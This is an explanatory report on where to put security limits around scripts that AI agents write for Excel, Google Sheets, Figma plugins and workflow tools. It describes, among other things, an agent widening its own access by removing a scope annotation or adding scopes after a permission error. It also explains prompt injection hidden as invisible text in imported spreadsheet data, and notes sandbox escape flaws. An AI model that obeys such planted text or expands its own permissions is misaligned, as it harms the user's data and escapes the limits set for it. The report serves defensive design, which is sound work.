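# Sandboxing scripts that AI agents write for spreadsheets, plugins and workflow tools

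## How agent-written scripts run inside business tools

Spreadsheets, office plugins and workflow tools can all run small programs. An employee might write a formula that totals a column, record a macro that reformats a report, or set up a job that copies figures between systems every night. People wrote this code themselves for decades, and now AI agents write it too. An agent is an AI model that can act in software as well as answer in text. Inside a business tool, it often acts by writing code.

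A *generated script* is any code that an agent writes for a business tool, whether it is a one-cell formula or a step in a scheduled workflow. The *host application* is the spreadsheet, plugin platform or workflow tool that runs the script. A *sandbox* is the set of enforced limits on what the script can read, change, contact and consume while it runs. People disagree about where an organisation should put those limits. Their placement matters because the scripts often run with an employee's own access to *live data*, meaning the records a business currently relies on, not a copy or a test set.

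Much of that data sits in spreadsheets. In an Association for Financial Professionals survey reported by CFO Dive, 96% of responding financial planners and analysts used spreadsheets for planning, and 93% used them for reporting at least weekly. In September 2025, Microsoft previewed an Excel agent called Agent Mode, which is now part of Copilot in Excel. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)*, the setting that lets Copilot edit a workbook directly was on by default for many users by spring 2026.

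In a hypothetical case, an analyst keeps her company's confidential revenue forecast in an Excel workbook that the finance team shares. She downloads a file of industry benchmarks, mostly regional growth rates, and asks an agent to merge it into the forecast. Afterwards, she asks the agent to schedule a monthly job that posts the totals to the ledger, the accounting system from which the company reports its results.

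Microsoft (2026) suggests asking Copilot to update a forecast with market data or close the books, and its own finance department uses Copilot in accounting, tax and treasury work. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* lists skills, in early access, that draft journal entries, the individual postings in a ledger. Microsoft's *AI solution overviews* describes an agent that connects to the accounting software SAP so that the company's accountants can post such entries. However, on its help page for Copilot in Excel, Microsoft still tells users to avoid it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance.

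### From request to result

A large workbook holds more than a model can take in at once. When the analyst types her request, Excel therefore sends a compact "blueprint" of the workbook with it, as tmobrien, a Microsoft employee, explained in *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (2025). The blueprint summarises the layout of the sheets, their values, objects such as charts, and the dependencies between formulas. The model can then request more detail, but it may miss cells it never requests. Any text it retrieves, including text a stranger typed into a cell, becomes part of the input it uses to decide what to do next.

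The agent then plans the job and writes code. In Microsoft's *How Excel got agentic*, Mukul Singh, a director of science at the company, gave the example of a pivot table (a kind of summary table). When a person clicks the button to create one, Excel runs five or ten lines of code. The agent writes those lines itself instead of clicking the button. Almost every Excel feature can be controlled by code in this way, so an agent that can write the code can do most of what a person can do with the mouse. Before it acts, the agent also writes small tests that describe what the result should look like.

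In Microsoft's test set-up, tmobrien wrote, the code then ran in a JavaScript runtime, the engine that executes JavaScript programs, and changed the workbook through Excel's programming interface. For the product that customers use, Microsoft specifies only that code runs through Copilot's existing tools in "approved environments". Since April 2026, Copilot has also been able to run Python during an edit, either at the user's request or without being asked.

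*Write-back* is what a script returns to a workbook or database, and it can consist of values, formulas, images or further code. The analyst's sheet would get a new column of benchmark rates and some formulas that compare them with her own. Singh's team learned that users want an agent to show its work on the sheet, so Copilot computes with live formulas instead of pasting in finished numbers. These formulas keep recalculating after the agent has stopped, which means part of the generated script keeps running after the session ends. With automatic saving on, the edits also reach the shared file while Copilot is still working, and Microsoft warns that anyone with access can see and use them.

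Last, the agent reads the results and any error messages, compares them with what it expected, and either stops or repeats the cycle. Singh recalled that OpenAI's o1 was the first model to show signs of managing this. When it got an error for trying to put a pivot table on cells that already held data, it looked for another way, whereas earlier models had repeated the mistake or given up. It would keep going for twenty or thirty actions, though it still could not finish complex tasks.

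The loop ends when the system assesses the task as complete, though a person might have stopped it earlier or later. Nobody has to watch it run. Customers had told Singh's team they would never wait more than a minute for an answer. Then a rival product, Shortcut, spent 25 minutes on a single query and produced impressive work, and within a week people were happy to submit a request and walk away. Copilot on an iPhone can now keep working in the cloud after the user puts the phone down. An agent can therefore write and run a long chain of scripts, each building on the last, before anyone looks at the sheet.

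### Where the code runs, and as whom

Each of the analyst's two requests could produce several kinds of code. The common kinds differ in where they run and whose identity they use, and the damage a script can do depends a good deal on both.

- Cell formulas run in the host application's calculation engine whenever the sheet recalculates. They have no identity of their own and simply compute in the session of whoever has the workbook open. Most of them touch only other cells, but a few functions fetch material from a web address.
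- Office Scripts are small programs for Excel, written in a relative of JavaScript, and they run in a JavaScript runtime when a person or a workflow starts them. They work on a workbook that the person can already open. According to Microsoft's *Differences between Office Scripts and VBA macros*, they cannot reach the machine the workbook is on, and they do not hold the user's login tokens, so they cannot use that login to call outside services in the user's name. Microsoft's *Introduction to Office Scripts in Excel* lists drafting with AI as a preview feature. Employees can share scripts across an organisation, which means that one agent's draft may end up running on many people's files.
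- Google Apps Script, the equivalent for Google Sheets and Docs, runs on Google's servers. Its identity varies with the way it starts. Google runs a script attached to a spreadsheet as the person at the keyboard, a custom spreadsheet function as an anonymous user, and a web app as either its visitor or its owner. A script that a trigger sets off (a time of day, say, or an edit to the sheet) runs as the person who created the trigger.
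- Python in Excel runs in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel* states that the code has no access to the user's account or login token.
- Plugins for Microsoft's programs, which the company calls Office Add-ins, run in JavaScript or browser runtimes embedded in Office, as Microsoft explains. They act on the document that the user has open, and many also pass data to a server that the plugin's vendor operates under an account of its own. Some agents are themselves plugins. Anthropic's Claude for Excel is one.
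- Workflow code steps run in the workflow service's cloud or, in the case of a "desktop flow", on one of the company's machines. Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow tool, can run an Office Script on a schedule with nobody opening Excel, and Microsoft cautions that the action which does this gives "significant access" to the workbook and its data. For a desktop flow, Power Automate checks the permissions of a designated "run owner". By default, Microsoft notes, that is whoever created the connection.

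Other people can edit the data a scheduled job uses after someone sets it up. If the analyst's monthly job runs under her identity, a colleague who changes the forecast in March alters what the job posts in her name in April. The job may also bypass checks that apply to her. Many companies make employees log in again after a set number of hours, but according to Google's documentation, Apps Script does not enforce that interval, because no user is present to respond when a trigger runs a script.

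### Three sources of harm

The most common failure is an honest mistake, where the code runs as written but does the wrong thing. The benchmark file might give revenue in thousands while the forecast uses millions. The agent might match "Asia" to a row that excludes Japan, or overwrite a column of figures that the board has already approved.

Such mistakes are still common. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested 20 configurations of recent models on 70 requests from working professionals, each about a complete workbook or data file. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. In a task about rents, Muse Spark 1.3 left out three tenancies that the workbook listed on a separate tab, one of them behind a filter. These scores probably understate everyday performance, because the professionals started from work at which models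 had failed them, and an attempt fails if it misses a single requirement. They also measure answers about workbooks, not edits to them.

The closest evidence on edits is *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), although newer models have since replaced the ones it covers. In the financial modelling tasks, its best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, got about 90% of the necessary cells right, but only 34% of the finished workbooks were entirely correct. Models failed mainly because they inspected the workbook too little or edited the wrong cells. These errors are dangerous because a forecast that is 90% right looks finished. Microsoft's developers saw the same problem when they built Copilot. Many spreadsheet errors are "silent", in tmobrien's word, because the formula returns a plausible number and nobody notices until later work depends on it. *MBABench* (2026) documents a related problem in finance tasks,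 where agents pasted in fixed values instead of formulas. The values were usually correct but would become outdated as soon as somebody changed an input.

In a prompt injection, someone who intends harm places text in data that an agent reads, and the agent wrongly follows that text as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the usual situation: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the outside source and needs no access to the agent. In the analyst's case the outside source is the benchmark file, and the attacker is anyone who wrote it or tampered with it before she downloaded it.

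Even a capable model can fall for this because it has no built-in division between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this standard explanation. In SQL injection, a much older attack, somebody types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers learned to stop it because a database handles commands and data separately, so they can ensure that it never executes what arrives as data. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the data as data or by training the model to give less weight to instructions that appear in it. Neither method puts a real boundary inside the model, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever create one. David C proposes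 treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that an outsider may at some point trick into misusing its authority, and limiting that authority.

Outsiders can get text into a spreadsheet in many ways. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a guide by the security firm PromptArmor, lists tables exported from systems in which customers or job candidates can type freely, incoming emails that software turns into rows, and templates from suppliers. An attacker usually hides the text from human readers, for example by making it white on a white background. In two data leaks that PromptArmor disclosed in spreadsheet agents, the hidden text was in imported reference data.

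The host application can also have a flaw that stops it from enforcing a limit its maker believes is in place, even when neither the agent nor the data is malicious. The security testing company NetSPI reported a small example in *A First Look at Python in Excel*. Microsoft describes the Python in Excel container as having no network access, but NetSPI found that code inside could still make DNS lookups, which translate a web name into a numerical address. Microsoft may have closed that gap since.

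It helps to distinguish these sources of harm because a remedy for one may not address another. A better model will make fewer mistakes and may resist more injections, but it cannot fix a bug in the runtime. Patching that bug does not stop mistaken scripts, because they can do harm without breaking any limit. For example, a script can overwrite the board's approved figures using only the access the analyst already has. Many injected scripts also need no extra access, which is the main reason a sandbox that only stops code from escaping may not be enough.

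### Why controls for macro viruses miss text in a cell

Companies already have defences against hostile spreadsheets, built up over decades of macro viruses. A macro in VBA, the older programming language of desktop Office, has the same access to the user's desktop as Excel itself, so defenders learned to judge the file and the code inside it. Windows tags files that come from the internet, and Office blocks their macros. Administrators can allow all macros, none, or only those with a signed certificate. Excel's Protected View similarly blocks newer code by not running Python formulas in a workbook from the internet. The benchmark file passes all these checks because it contains only numbers and words. No harmful code exists until the agent reads those words and writes it. The code is then in the analyst's own trusted workbook, written by a tool that her company has approved. PromptArmor,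 which makes this argument, is a security firm with an interest in finding new dangers, but the argument follows from how the controls work. Scanning the cells for suspicious phrases would not help much either because, as David C observes, an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

### The four questions

Any sandbox for generated scripts has to define what a script may read and change, what outbound requests it may make, and how much running time, computing power and money it may use. Outbound requests are network calls from a script or formula to servers outside the host application.

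Sandboxing can be simple when nothing real is at stake, as in the test rig that Garre and colleagues built. Each agent worked in a container with a single input file. It could contact only the service that supplied the model, and it had to stop after 200 turns or an hour. It could change anything in the container, because the researchers graded only the text of its final answer.

The analyst's requests are harder to settle. To merge the files, a script has to read both the company's most confidential numbers and a stranger's text in the same session. It also has to change a workbook that colleagues are using. The monthly job is useless unless it can contact the ledger. It may also run while she is on holiday, so a fault that makes it retry endlessly could tie up the workbook in the week the finance team needs it most.

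There are five main views on where to put the boundary. The first is to isolate the running code, so that even a hostile script can reach little. The second is to reduce the script's permission scopes, the named grants that determine which files or services it may use on a person's behalf. The third is to replace the agent's free-form code with fixed operations, which are predefined actions with typed inputs, such as "sort this table". The fourth is to have somebody check what the agent proposes before it takes effect. The fifth is to run scripts on a copy of the data, from which the company transfers only the changes it has checked and accepted to the live version.

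## The case for isolating the code

The case for isolation assumes that any generated script might be hostile. A company therefore runs each script in a temporary environment with no login credentials, no network connection, and only the files the task needs. A harmful script can then damage only that environment, which the company will discard anyway, and nobody has to decide whether the code is safe before running it. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for AI agents in finance, applies this rule to all code an agent writes. Microsoft likewise assumes that everything inside the Python in Excel container is malicious.

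Judging the code is hard, partly because there is so much of it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes coding tasks in which an agent runs commands and snippets dozens of times a minute. Reviewers also miss things even when they have time. Figma, which makes a design tool, checks new plugins by hand for user experience but does not rely on those checks for security (*An update on plugin security*, 2019).

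Isolation also works the same way whatever made the script harmful. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as an attacker with full control inside the sandbox, whether a prompt injection or the model's own error turned it hostile. A script that tries to delete the files on the analyst's laptop fails in either case, because those files are not in the sandbox.

If the vendor builds the sandbox into the host application, employees don't have to do anything. This matters because people often skip security tools they have to set up themselves. In an informal survey, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was small and came largely from his own networks, so the figure is only rough.

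### Five levels of isolation

Levels of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host machine a script shares. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use these by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel.

The weakest level of isolation is a restricted interpreter. An interpreter is the program that runs a script, and a restricted one leaves out risky functions, such as those that open files or network connections. The script still runs inside the host application and shares its memory, so a single bug, or one risky function the developers forgot to remove, can expose whatever the application can reach. In a spreadsheet program, that might include every open workbook.

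Programmers can compile code from many languages into WebAssembly, a compact instruction format. A WebAssembly program gets one block of memory and cannot address anything outside it. *Kirin* (Bauer, Werner and Borges, 2026) explains that, by default, the program can only compute, change its own memory and call functions that the host supplies. It gets files or a network connection only if the host adds them. The runtime that executes WebAssembly is ordinary software, and a bug in it, or in a function that the host supplies, could expose the process that contains the runtime. *Type-Checked Compliance* therefore goes too far in describing this sandbox as mathematically secure.

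A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still makes its system calls to the host machine's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for securing agents on server clusters, warns that one kernel vulnerability can be enough for a program to escape its container. An attacker could then reach the host machine and whatever else runs on it.

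gVisor, the best-known user-space kernel, sits between the script and the real kernel and answers most of the script's system calls itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found in *AI Code Sandboxes* that gVisor's filter let it make only 84 kinds of system call to the host, compared with 361 in the standard profile for Docker containers. A flaw in gVisor would expose the gVisor process, but to take over the machine, an attacker would usually need a second flaw that those 84 calls can reach.

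The strongest level of isolation runs the script in its own virtual machine. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, each with a separate kernel, and a microVM is a virtual machine cut down so that it starts quickly. A script that takes over the entire kernel of its microVM is still confined to that microVM. To escape, it has to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, and such a flaw could expose the host.

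Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran five products on the same server and checked each for 28 details of the host machine that a script should not see. Two microVM products revealed none and a third revealed one, the processor model. gVisor revealed two. Daytona, a container product, revealed ten, including the serial numbers of the server's disks. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off some standard protections, so a carefully configured container may reveal fewer, but it would still share the host's kernel.

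The order of strength is less clear on another of their measures, which counts how many of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks a script could reach in each product. A script could reach 5 in gVisor, 7, 11 and 12 in the three microVM products, and 11 in Daytona. A script that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, but the spread among microVMs suggests that a vendor's settings matter as well as the type of sandbox.

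Sandboxes also need prompt updates. The developers of the underlying engines generally had fixes ready when a flaw became public, yet some products still used versions more than a year old. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) and *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describe flaws in hosted sandboxes that researchers reported in 2026. A company choosing a sandbox should therefore ask how fast the vendor installs fixes, as well as which level of isolation it uses.

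### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation does not always mean a slower start. In the table below, the approximate start-up times for Docker, gVisor and Firecracker (a microVM engine) come from Wang and Zheng. The WebAssembly time comes from Bauer and colleagues, who measured 339 milliseconds for Docker on the same machine. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) compared the memory use of one small telecoms app in WebAssembly and in a container. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured the memory use of containers in which agents worked on general tasks. The microVM memory figure comes from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

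| Level | Start-up time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | Almost none if the interpreter is already running | Shared with the host application |
| WebAssembly | 85 ms | About 32 MB for the small app |
| Container | About 300 ms | About 28 MB for the small app; 50 MB idle and 200 MB at peak for an agent |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | About 200 ms | No comparable figure |
| microVM | About 100 ms | About 500 MB assigned by default in two products |

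These numbers come from different machines and workloads, so small differences mean little. Wang and Zheng also have their own lightweight sandbox to promote, which starts in about 6 milliseconds but shares the host's kernel. Even so, they recommend a microVM when hostile code from several customers runs on one machine.

WebAssembly's main drawback is that it slows heavy computation. Bauer and colleagues found that requests to multiply large matrices took about three and a half times as long in WebAssembly as in Docker. That slowdown would hardly matter for a comparison of regional growth rates, but it could matter for a large simulation.

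An empty sandbox is also of little use to a data script, which needs packages, the ready-made code libraries that handle tables or charts. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container with three large packages took 17.4 seconds to start before it could run any code, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. With a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox's memory with a package already loaded, each of the three was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

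Destroying a sandbox after every script need not cause long delays. In tests, restoring a snapshot took roughly 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 32 MB snapshot with four common data packages would take about 0.42 seconds. Any package the script needs that is missing from the snapshot adds its own loading time, while packages the script does not need make the snapshot slower to restore. The tested system therefore keeps several small snapshots, picks the one with the lowest expected total time for each script, and destroys the container afterwards.

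Keeping a sandbox open can use more resources than starting a new one for each run. *TideSand* (2026) shows that agent sandboxes use the processor in short bursts but hold their memory between bursts. An analyst may leave a workbook open all day but run code for only a few seconds. A large server can have enough memory for many sandboxes. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, 512 containers needed about 100 GB at their peak, or 5% of the machine's memory.

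### Limits on time, memory and computing power

A script that has access to nothing it could attack can still run forever or fill the memory, so a sandbox also needs to limit the resources a script can use. Shopify's *Function APIs* sets strict limits for the custom code that online shops run during checkout. For a cart of up to 200 items, a function may execute at most 11 million instructions. It may use up to 10 MB of working memory, receive up to 128 kB of data and return up to 20 kB.

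Shopify limits the number of instructions a function can run, which it can count because the functions run in WebAssembly. Under a time limit, the same script may finish on a quiet server but be stopped on a busy one. An instruction count does not depend on the server's load. Shopify also bans clocks and random numbers, so a function should give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, which makes mistakes easier to reproduce.

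LivePerson, a customer messaging company, limits each function on its platform to 256 MB of memory and half a processor core, and stops any function that exceeds those limits. But one running instance handles many requests to save start-up time, so something left in memory by one request could affect the next. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a short-lived sandbox for each session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to another.

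The workflow tool needs caps on retries and total spending as well as a budget for each run. With that budget alone, a faulty monthly job could retry endlessly, because every attempt may stay within its limits.

### Python in Excel

Python in Excel isolates code strongly and gives it very limited access to anything outside. Each workbook gets its own container, which a hypervisor separates from everything else, so code in one workbook should not be able to interfere with code in another. Microsoft creates these containers in advance to shorten the wait. It destroys a container when the workbook closes or the container times out, and no data carries over to the next session.

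Inside the container, the code can write to the disk and run system commands, but only under an account with minimal privileges. Microsoft can allow this because the container holds no user token and has no network access. However, NetSPI found that DNS lookups still worked, which shows why such a claim should be tested.

The code receives data only when a Python formula refers to a range of cells or a Power Query connection, which is Excel's link to an outside data source. Excel passes in the values, but the code cannot read the formulas behind them or the workbook's charts, pivot tables or macros. The code can return results only as values or images in the cell holding the Python formula. It cannot return a macro or another formula, which blocks one way of smuggling instructions back into the workbook.

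Suppose the analyst's agent writes a Python formula that compares the benchmark growth rates with her own. If the formula refers only to those two columns, the code never receives the rest of the forecast. If the code treats thousands as millions, the wrong answer appears in the formula's own cell and the board's approved figures don't change. Other formulas may still use that answer and carry the error further.

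Administrators can choose among three warning settings in the Windows registry, where Windows stores its configuration:

- By default, Excel shows no security warning for Python formulas.
- With the second setting, Excel shows a warning when someone opens a workbook that contains a Python formula.
- The third setting stops Python formulas from running at all, and their cells show the error #BLOCKED!.

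The default follows from the reasoning behind isolation. If the container is safe, there is no reason to ask an employee for a decision she cannot make well. The warning would also do little about agents, because it appears when a workbook opens, and an agent typically adds its formula to a workbook that is already open. A company that distrusts the container has to use the third setting and give up the feature.

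Microsoft patches the container's operating system automatically, but an existing workbook keeps the versions of Python and its libraries it was created with until a user accepts an upgrade. This keeps the numbers consistent from one month to the next, though an old workbook may keep running old library code.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a separate code interpreter, which writes and runs Python to answer users' questions. Microsoft starts a fresh virtual machine whenever it runs code, blocks all traffic in and out, and deletes the machine after the session. It also sets limits on time, processor use, memory and disk space. Microsoft scans the code as it runs, and if the code tries to open restricted files or gain extra privileges, the system ends the session and alerts a security team. Scanning involves some judgement of the code, but it is only an extra layer, because the virtual machine should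 contain the script even if the scan misses something.

The two products differ most in their limits on what can enter and leave. Microsoft specifies these limits for Python in Excel. Its security description of the code interpreter deals mainly with the machine that runs the code and gives no comparable limit on the form of the results. A company that wants to know how the interpreter could affect its records therefore has to look at what Copilot does with the output.

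### Figma's plugin interpreter

Figma's plugin system is an example of isolating code inside an interactive application, where a separate machine for every plugin might be too slow or awkward. Its first design was a restricted interpreter that ran plugins in the browser's own JavaScript engine, behind a layer of code called the Realms shim that was meant to keep them away from the rest of the page. The design was fast, and developers could debug their plugins easily.

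In September 2019, researchers disclosed several flaws in the shim. The same engine ran the code on both sides of the boundary, so it could confuse an object from outside the sandbox with one from inside, and a plugin could have used that confusion to escape. Figma patched the flaws, audited the published plugins and found no sign that any had exploited them. It then moved plugins to QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that it had compiled to WebAssembly. Objects in QuickJS have such a different form from those outside the sandbox that this kind of confusion is impossible. Some plugins became slower. The change took only nine days from start to release, because Figma had prepared QuickJS as a backup and built the system so that it could swap engines.

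More recent evidence about the design is limited. *Figma Plugin Template*, an undated guide by the outside developer bromso, describes plugin code running in Figma's own JavaScript environment, while the plugin's buttons and menus run in a sandboxed frame of the web page. Ethosfera, another undated outside source, mentions QuickJS and WebAssembly. Both are consistent with the 2019 account, but Figma may have changed the details since.

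Agents have made this sandbox more important. Park (2026) reports in *Figma Design Agent Upgrade* that users can now ask Figma's agent to write a reusable plugin, which used to require programming skills. The agent instructions in skills.sh's *figma-use* also describe a tool that runs JavaScript directly in a Figma file. Neither source specifies which engine runs this code. The instructions in skills.sh's *figma-generative-plugins* tell agents never to put passwords or access keys in a plugin, because anyone with access to the plugin can read its source. An interpreter cannot protect secrets written into the code.

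### Protecting the data as well as the computer

The main objection to isolation is that it protects the computer but not the data inside the sandbox. A Figma plugin needs access to designs to edit them, so a bad plugin can damage a design without escaping the sandbox.

Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary between the sandbox and the host machine protects the machine's files and programs, while the boundary between the sandbox and the outside world protects the data placed in the sandbox. Strengthening the first does not strengthen the second. A script that can read the revenue forecast and make outbound requests can send the forecast out of even a flawless virtual machine.

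Defenders of isolation reply that a company can limit the data a script receives and what it can return. Shopify does this with its functions. A developer writes a query that lists the data a function needs, and Shopify runs the query and passes in only the result. The function returns a list of operations, such as discounts, for Shopify to carry out. A faulty function might still offer a bad discount, but it could not rewrite the customer list because it never accesses the shop's database.

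Wang and Zheng apply a similar idea to prompt injection. A task becomes dangerous when one script has access to private data, reads a stranger's text and can contact the outside world. Putting the whole task in one sandbox does not help if the task needs all three, so Wang and Zheng divide it into stages with different limits. In the analyst's case, the first script could read the benchmark file with no access to the network or the forecast, and pass on only a list of known regions with a number for each. A second script would combine those numbers with the forecast without reading the stranger's text. The first script could still pass on false growth rates, because the sandbox limits what each stage can do but does not check whether its output is true.

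This reply is convincing when somebody knows in advance what a script will need, but agents often find out along the way. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent loaded new packages after its first step, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. The data an agent needs probably changes in the same way. If a company fixes the inputs too tightly, it will block useful work, but letting the agent widen them gives up part of the protection.

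It therefore matters who sets the limits on what the code can read. With Shopify, a developer writes the query before the function runs, and the company's app store bans apps that edit and run function code on the fly. In Python in Excel, whoever writes the formula chooses the cells. If an agent writes it, a prompt injection could lead the agent to include the whole forecast. The code still couldn't send the data anywhere, because it has no network connection, but ordinary formulas could leak it.

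The container also does not cover the code Copilot uses to edit a workbook directly, which it must do to merge the benchmark file into the forecast. The monthly job is an even harder case, because a script with no network access or login cannot post to the ledger. The company has to give the script a network connection and an identity, and the harm the job can do then depends largely on what that identity is allowed to do.

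## The case for limiting the script's permissions

A script that holds a valid token, which a service accepts in place of a password, can do whatever the token allows, however strong the script's sandbox is. If the token covers every file in an employee's online drive, a few lines of code can copy or delete them all, and the drive will treat each request as the employee's own. People who want to limit permissions therefore care more about whose permissions the code has than about where it runs. They would give the analyst's script access only to the forecast, so that a mistake or a prompt injection could damage one file at worst.

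Most business tools grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited use of an account without sharing the password. The program requests specific permissions, called scopes, the person approves them on a consent screen, and the program receives a token that works only for those scopes. The protection this gives depends heavily on who chooses the scopes. In Google Apps Script, that is often whoever writes the code, which may now be an agent.

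### How Apps Script chooses scopes

According to Google, Apps Script determines a script's scopes by scanning it for function calls. A consent screen lists these scopes when the user first runs the script. Programmers never have to think about scopes, which is convenient, but the scan tends to include too many. Even a commented-out line can add one, and Google acknowledges that a script may request more access than it needs.

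A script may request far more access than it needs. Poehnelt, in *Currentonly Scopes in Google Apps Script*, describes a script that works only on the open spreadsheet but may still request permission to read and change every spreadsheet in the user's Drive. Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons* warns that Apps Script may by default assign a scope that gives full access to the user's Gmail account, and Google's sample code requests that scope for a function that sends one message.

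A programmer can narrow file access by adding the annotation `@OnlyCurrentDoc` to the script. Apps Script then tries to limit the access request to the file the script is running in. According to Poehnelt, the consent screen then shows a request to edit "this spreadsheet" instead of "all your Google Sheets spreadsheets".

Suppose the analyst's company used Google Sheets. Her agent writes a script that adds a column to the open forecast, which requires access only to that file. She then asks the agent to include last year's figures from another workbook. It adds a line to open that workbook by its ID, but the line fails because the script can access only the current file. The easiest fix is to remove the annotation that sets this limit. The next time the script runs, it requests access to all her spreadsheets, although it needs only one more.

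Other small additions have similar effects:

| What the agent adds | What the script then needs |
|---|---|
| A line that opens another spreadsheet | Access to all the user's spreadsheets |
| Google's advanced Sheets service, for features the basic one lacks | Access to all spreadsheets, often even with the annotation in place |
| A direct call to Google's programming interface for Sheets | Access to all spreadsheets |
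| A call to an outside web address | A separate scope for outbound requests |
| A line that sends an email | In Google's sample, full access to Gmail |

A developer can prevent this drift by listing the permitted scopes in the project's manifest, a settings file that accompanies the code. Any line of code that needs another scope will then fail. This works only if the agent can't edit the manifest, because it may well respond to a permission error by adding the missing scope.

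Google asks the user for further authorization when a code change adds a new service. But if the analyst has already approved access to all her spreadsheets, the agent can rewrite the script many times within that grant, and she may never see another prompt. Her approval covers the project, even if its code later changes completely. This was less of a problem when an employee edited a macro twice a year. GadgetBond's *Gemini in Apps Script is now generally available* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google released an assistant that writes and debugs these scripts from plain-language requests, so more people will be approving permissions for code they can't read.

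Google checks published scripts more closely than private ones. A public add-on must request the narrowest scopes that do the job and may have to pass verification if it touches user data, but private apps can use even the most restricted scopes freely. A script that an agent writes for one finance team would normally stay private and so avoid verification.

### Whose access the script uses

Scopes limit the kinds of access a script has, but the identity it runs under determines whose files it can reach. A custom spreadsheet function runs anonymously, so it has no access to private mail or files. This is close to ideal for a calculation that needs only the values in a few cells. For example, an agent could compare two columns of growth rates this way without using the analyst's account.

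Triggers are much riskier because they run under their creator's identity and cannot show a consent screen. A run fails at once if a permission is missing, so Google recommends that a script request all its permissions when the user sets up the trigger. This makes the job more reliable, but every monthly run then has the permissions the analyst granted at setup, until she revokes them in her account settings.

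Web apps can extend one person's access to others. Google notes that visitors may see no authorization request when an app runs under its owner's identity. If an agent built such an app so that colleagues could submit their figures, each colleague would be acting through the analyst's account. The app's code, which none of them had read, would determine what they could do with that account.

### Office Scripts and outbound requests

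Microsoft limits Office Scripts partly by where they run. A script can call an outside service when a person runs it in Excel, but the same call normally fails when Power Automate runs the script. Microsoft's *Platform limits and requirements with Office Scripts* explains that this restriction is meant to uphold data loss prevention policies, which are a company's rules about where its data may go. External calls are also unsupported for scripts on a SharePoint site.

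Under this rule, the script in the analyst's monthly job can add up the forecast and return the totals, but it can't send them anywhere. A separate step in the workflow has to post them to the ledger through its own connection, so the script never needs the ledger's login. An administrator can control that connection without reading the script. However, if the script returns incorrect totals, the next step will still post them.

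Microsoft warns that scripts in Power Automate run outside the organisation and its firewalls. Administrators who consider this too risky can disable the Excel connector in Power Automate or turn off Office Scripts. Microsoft also recommends considering blocking access to Power Automate from devices the company does not manage. Each user can run at most 1,600 script steps a day, which would eventually stop a job stuck retrying.

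Scripts that people run in Excel have fewer restrictions. Microsoft cautions that their outbound calls may expose sensitive data. Office Scripts also can't sign in to an outside service through OAuth and have nowhere to store its keys, so the author has to write a key into the code or have the script read it from another source. An agent connecting to a paid data service might paste the key into the code, where colleagues who receive the script could find it.

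Companies can restrict individual workbooks with Information Rights Management, a Microsoft system for controlling what people may do with a file. If an administrator removes the right to copy or extract content from a workbook, scripts in it can no longer make outbound calls. This is a good defence for a confidential forecast because it does not depend on the script's author being careful. A company firewall can block calls more broadly.

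Microsoft's *Manage Office Scripts settings* describes three wider controls, which determine whether employees can use the scripts, share them with colleagues, and run them in Power Automate. All three are on by default, and an administrator can restrict each to one group of employees. They are poorly suited to emergencies because a change can take up to 48 hours to take effect, and employees can still run scripts that colleagues shared before the administrator turned sharing off.

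In October 2025, Microsoft moved these controls to a different administration service. Companies that had changed them had to set them again there, or all three would return to "enabled". An administrator who turned off Office Scripts before the move should check that they are still off.

### Manifests, web addresses and connectors

Plugins declare their permissions in a manifest. Microsoft's *Privacy and security for Office Add-ins* describes levels such as ReadDocument, which lets a plugin read a document, and WriteDocument, which lets it insert content without reading what is already there. Users can see the level before they install the plugin, and Office blocks any function outside it. A plugin that inserts exchange rates needs only WriteDocument, and at that level a bug could damage a sheet but could not expose the data already in it.

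Declaring permissions in a manifest works well when a plugin does one thing. An agent plugin is harder to limit because its vendor has to write the manifest before knowing what users will ask for. The vendor will probably request the access that the most demanding task might need, and every script the agent writes inside the plugin can use that access. The permission levels also separate reading from writing, but they can't restrict a script to particular sheets.

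Some manifests restrict network access too. Google's *Allowlist URLs* explains how a developer can give a script an allowlist, which names the only web addresses the script may contact. Google requires an allowlist for versioned releases but not for test deployments. Office plugins follow the browser's same-origin policy, which by default stops a page from calling servers other than its own. Microsoft's guidance describes how developers can work around that policy, so relying on it against hostile code would be unwise.

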